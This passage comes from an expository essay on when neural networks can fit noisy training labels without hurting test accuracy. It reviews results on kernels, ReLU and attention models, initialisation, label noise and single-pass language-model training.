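A better reply is that the relevant dimensions are those of the network's internal representation, which can have far more directions than the image has pixels. That helps only if the variance is spread over enough of those directions. Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel methods, including the one that describes very wide ReLU networks whose weights hardly change during training. These methods have infinitely many features, but the variance of the i-th strongest feature falls as i^(−α), with α greater than 1. When such a method fits noisy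 training data exactly, its squared error on new data tends to ασ² as the training set grows, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and the lowest possible error. For the ReLU kernel on inputs that fill a k-dimensional surface, α is (k + 1)/k, so fitting the noise adds σ²/k. With k = 10, the error remains 10% above the lowest possible even with unlimited data.

The drawback therefore depends on how many directions the data really varies in, and having infinitely many features does not remove it. A trained network could plausibly learn a representation with better properties than this fixed one, but the two-layer theorems don't show this.

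### Noise with heavier tails

Gaussian noise vectors in high dimension have nearly equal lengths, so the network memorises all the images at similar speeds. Their entries also very rarely take extreme values. Hashimoto and colleagues relax both properties for the linear classifier with the largest margin. They multiply each example's noise by its own random factor, so the lengths can differ, and require only that each noise entry has a finite average r-th power, for some r between 2 and 4. They prove that overfitting can still be benign.

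Heavier tails require more dimensions. With equal variances, and ignoring constants, d must exceed the larger of n^(8/r) and n^(2/(r−2)). For 100 examples, that is 10,000 dimensions if r = 4, about 215,000 if r = 3, and 100 million if r = 2.5. So Gaussian noise is not essential, at least for linear classifiers, but the proof for heavier tails needs even more dimensions relative to the number of examples, and high dimension is already the least realistic assumption. For networks, *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* allows noise that differs between classes, provided its tails are about as light as a Gaussian's.

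### A signal that no linear classifier can use

In the basic recipe, the signal is μ for one class and −μ for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the two signals. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) replaces this signal with a pattern based on XOR, the logical operation "one or the other but not both". For two perpendicular vectors a and b, the signal patch of a plus image is a + b or −a − b, and that of a minus image is a − b or b − a. Each input and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, so any linear classifier gets half of new images wrong.

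A ReLU network can divide the patterns among its filters. The plus filters that happen to respond positively to a + b at the start grow in that direction, and the other plus filters grow towards −a − b. Meng and colleagues prove that the threshold is the one Kou and colleagues found, where n|μ|⁴ is about σₚ⁴d, so the harder pattern needs no more data, up to a constant factor.

The proof limits how similar the two classes can look. If a + b and a − b form an angle θ, each minus image also pushes the plus filters along a + b, with cos θ times the strength of a plus image. The proof shows only that no image pushes more than about twice as hard as another, so it requires cos θ to be below 1/2.

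Their simulations went outside these limits. They set cos θ to 0.8, flipped 10% of the labels, and trained on between 4 and 598 images with 200 numbers per patch. For 598 images, n² is more than 350,000. The lines of equal test accuracy were still straight when they plotted n against σₚ⁴d/|μ|⁴, as the threshold predicts, and when they fixed n at 80 and varied the dimension from 10 to 406. This is good evidence that the scaling holds well beyond what anyone has proved, although these experiments still used a signal in its own patch and noise that carried no information about the label.

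### The second layer and the starting weights

Fixing the second layer is probably one of the harmless assumptions. It makes each filter support the same class throughout training, which is why the signal coefficients in Cao and colleagues' proof never decrease. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) let both layers change and still found benign overfitting in high dimension. However, they used a very simple task in which the correct label is always positive, and they assumed that training ends near a solution with the largest margin, or else restricted the noise level and the width.

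The size of the starting weights matters more. With 100 images and 100,000 dimensions, Kou and colleagues require the starting weights to have a standard deviation below 0.0001 divided by an unspecified constant. A common default is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which gives 0.003 here. The smaller size ensures that the random starting weights contribute almost nothing to the trained network's response to new noise.

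Meng and colleagues prove a second theorem, for patterns with cos θ close to 1, using starting weights of about nm/(σₚd), where m is the number of filters per class. These random starting weights respond to a new noise vector with a strength of about nm/√d, while the learned signal is about n|μ|²/(σₚ²d). Both are proportional to n, so n cancels from the condition for low test error, and more data no longer makes the condition easier to meet. This happens because the starting weights increase with n, which an engineer would not choose. But the example shows that the form of the threshold can depend on the size of the starting weights, which people rarely think of as part of the learning problem.

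### A network designed for few dimensions

Benign overfitting can also result from the choice of initialisation instead of high dimension. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) keeps the number of dimensions fixed while the number of training examples, n, grows. Its inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and its network predicts a number instead of a class.

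A small share of the neurons start with Gaussian weights and learn the overall pattern. Each of the others initially responds only on a tiny circular patch of the sphere, called a cap. In the theorem, the caps are so small that, with high probability, none contains two training points. The trained network is then a smooth curve plus a narrow spike at each training point that corrects the prediction to match the noisy label. On new inputs, the typical size of the spikes is at most √(n a^(d−1)), where a sets the size of the caps. With n = 1,000 training points on an ordinary sphere (d = 3) and an allowed failure probability of 10%, the theorem's formula gives a ≈ 0.00009, and the spikes change a typical prediction by less than 0.003.

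As n grows, both the training error and the avoidable part of the test error shrink to zero, and the network keeps this accuracy however long training continues. So benign overfitting requires some way to correct single points without disturbing the rest. High dimension provides one, but is not strictly necessary. Park and colleagues work in the regime where the weights barely move, so their network learns no new features and behaves much like Nikolaou's look-up table. Ordinary networks don't start this way, and I would not expect them to behave like this by accident.

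### Attention models

Transformers rely on *attention*. The model splits an input into tokens, such as image patches, and gives each token a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the output depends on the weighted average of the tokens. Three teams have studied simplified attention models on signal-and-noise data, where each input has one signal token and one or more noise tokens.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, find a threshold at n × SNR² of about 1. At an SNR of 0.1, their transformer needs about 100 images, while Cao and colleagues' network with q = 3 needs 1,000. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage of transformers, but the comparison depends on the other network's activation function. With 100 images and 100,000 dimensions, a ReLU network tolerates noise about 56 times as long as the signal, and the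 attention model only 10 times.

In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) add wrong labels and train the attention and output weights together. With a carefully chosen large step size, two steps of gradient descent are enough for benign overfitting. After the first step, the model fits the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples then have the largest losses, so the second step mostly strengthens the weights along their noise tokens. Attention shifts to the noise tokens in mislabelled examples and favours the signal token in correctly labelled examples and new inputs. In a simulation with a smaller step size, the same process took about 150 steps.

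Magen and colleagues prove that the solution with the largest margin misclassifies at least 6.25% of correctly labelled test data when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is well below 1/√n. In simulations with 900 dimensions, the boundary was close to SNR² = 2.1/n.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, reach a different conclusion about the same boundary. They train only the attention and keep the output weights fixed, already pointing towards the signals. The model does not fit the wrong labels when SNR² is well above 1/n, but it does when SNR² is well below 1/n, and it can still predict well on new data in that case.

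| | Jiang and colleagues | Magen and colleagues | Sakamoto and Sato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output weights | Fixed | Trained | Fixed, already aligned with the signals |
| SNR² well above 1/n | Low test error | Fits wrong labels, low test error | Ignores wrong labels, low test error |
| SNR² well below 1/n | High test error | High test error | Fits wrong labels, low test error if SNR² is above about d^(−1/4) |
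| Dimensions needed for 100 examples | About 10¹² near the threshold | At least 10⁴ | More than 10⁸ for benign overfitting |

The last row omits constants, logarithmic factors and, for Jiang and colleagues, the target loss. None of these theorems relaxes the dimension condition, and two make it much stricter.

In Sakamoto and Sato's benign case, the model fits the training set early and predicts well only much later, after a time that grows as e^(1/(n × SNR²)). If n × SNR² is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. Magen and colleagues describe the reverse order, where the model learns the signal first.

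Sakamoto and Sato also ran the experiment here that comes closest to testing the learned-representation reply. They took pretrained image and language models and retrained only the last attention layer, on small datasets with 10% wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 95.1% with 1,000 training images, but the model did not fit all the labels. It scored 95.9% with only 20 images, so most of its accuracy must have come from pretraining. On AG-news, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the training loss was almost zero at every dataset size, and test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000, so good features evidently do not guarantee that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

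### What wrong labels cost ordinary networks

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest example of tempered overfitting, in which fitting noise causes errors that persist even with more data. If 10% of the training labels are wrong at random and there is plenty of data, the classifier gets about 10% of new inputs wrong, even when we score it against the correct labels. More data brings the nearest training example closer to each new input but doesn't make that example's label more reliable.

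Kornowski and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks behave similarly when the input is a single number. All the correct labels are plus, and a share p of the training labels are flipped to minus. Wherever five neighbouring training points all have flipped labels, the network outputs minus over at least one of the gaps between them. Such runs make up about p⁵ of the data however large the dataset is, so the error does not fall to zero. This bound is very weak (for p = 0.1 it is 0.001%, times a constant). Under a stronger assumption about where training ends, they prove that the error is proportional to p.

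In high dimension, the same kind of network overfits benignly, and experiments at intermediate dimensions showed a gradual change towards this behaviour. The result depends on the bias terms, which are adjustable offsets inside the neurons that let the network predict the positive label for every input. Without them, overfitting can be catastrophic. In most of these results, width hardly matters once the network is wide enough to fit the data.

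*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) extends the tempered result to deep networks without requiring very high or very low dimension. It covers the smallest binary-weight network that fits the data and a typical random binary-weight network that fits it. Neither network is trained by gradient descent, but the result is evidence that tempered overfitting is not limited to shallow networks.

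The experiments support this. Mallinar and colleagues trained interpolating image networks on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers, with some of the training labels flipped. As the datasets grew, the plot of test error against the share of flipped labels approached a straight line with a slope of about one. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore raised test error by roughly 10 percentage points, much as it does for nearest neighbours. A three-layer network also failed to learn the rule "always plus" from noisy labels in ten dimensions.

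*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* argues that harmful overfitting is rare in modern networks. This is right if "harmful" means that predictions are useless, but the networks' error stays a constant amount above the best possible. When few labels are wrong, this excess error is small and easy to overlook. The evidence comes from moderate-sized datasets with randomly flipped labels. Real annotation errors cluster on ambiguous images and may behave differently.

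The assumption that gradient descent runs to near-zero loss can therefore affect the results. When Mallinar and colleagues stopped training the house-number networks early, test error approached zero as the amount of data grew, even with many flipped labels. The effect of assuming that every step uses the full training set is harder to judge. Engineers use small random batches, which the theorems of Kou and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues don't cover. Adam and random label flipping can both reverse the outcome in related models, so small batches might too.

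### Models that do not fit their training data

Large language models are even further from these theorems' assumptions. During pretraining they are usually trained on most of their text once or a few times, and they do not interpolate it. Interpolation would require a model to predict every next word in its training text with near certainty, even though many sentences could have continued differently. It would also require more capacity than Morris and colleagues estimate these models have.

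In a single pass through the data, every example is new to the model, so the loss on it just before the update is an unbiased estimate of test loss. The puzzle of how a model can fit everything and still predict well therefore hardly arises. Mallinar and colleagues saw the difference on a small scale. A simple network trained on noisy handwritten digits behaved benignly after one epoch, but was tempered when trained until it fitted every label.

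Signal and noise still compete when the network sees each image only once. In the two-patch update rules, a single pass over n images, one at a time, updates the signal coefficient up to n times and each noise coefficient at most once. The relative growth of signal and noise at the start is about the same as in full-batch training, but the network never returns to an image to finish memorising it. When a text appears hundreds of times, the network gets many more updates from it, which fits the finding that models copy often-repeated passages. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs is closer to the theorems' assumptions, and Sakamoto and Sato suggest it as the natural application of their results.

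### Which predictions survive

The most robust prediction is that examples with a shared pattern combine their influence, so a network can learn a weaker signal when it has more of them. This holds for ReLU networks, XOR patterns and attention, and simulations confirm it under conditions far from those the proofs assume. The idea that a network can use example-specific detail to fit a wrong label while keeping the shared rule also holds, though the detail and the rule usually interfere with each other when the data is not high-dimensional.

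The position of the threshold carries over much less well between models. It depends on n × SNR^q for one activation function, n|μ|⁴/(σₚ⁴d) for another and n × SNR² for some attention models. Larger starting weights can also change it. Whether a network learns the signal before or after it fits the wrong labels also varies between models that look almost the same.

The prediction that depends most on the models' set-up is that a network can fit every wrong label without losing test accuracy. The proofs assume either at least as many dimensions as examples, and usually far more, or an initialisation designed for the purpose. Image networks trained on CIFAR-10 meet neither condition, and their test accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels they fit.
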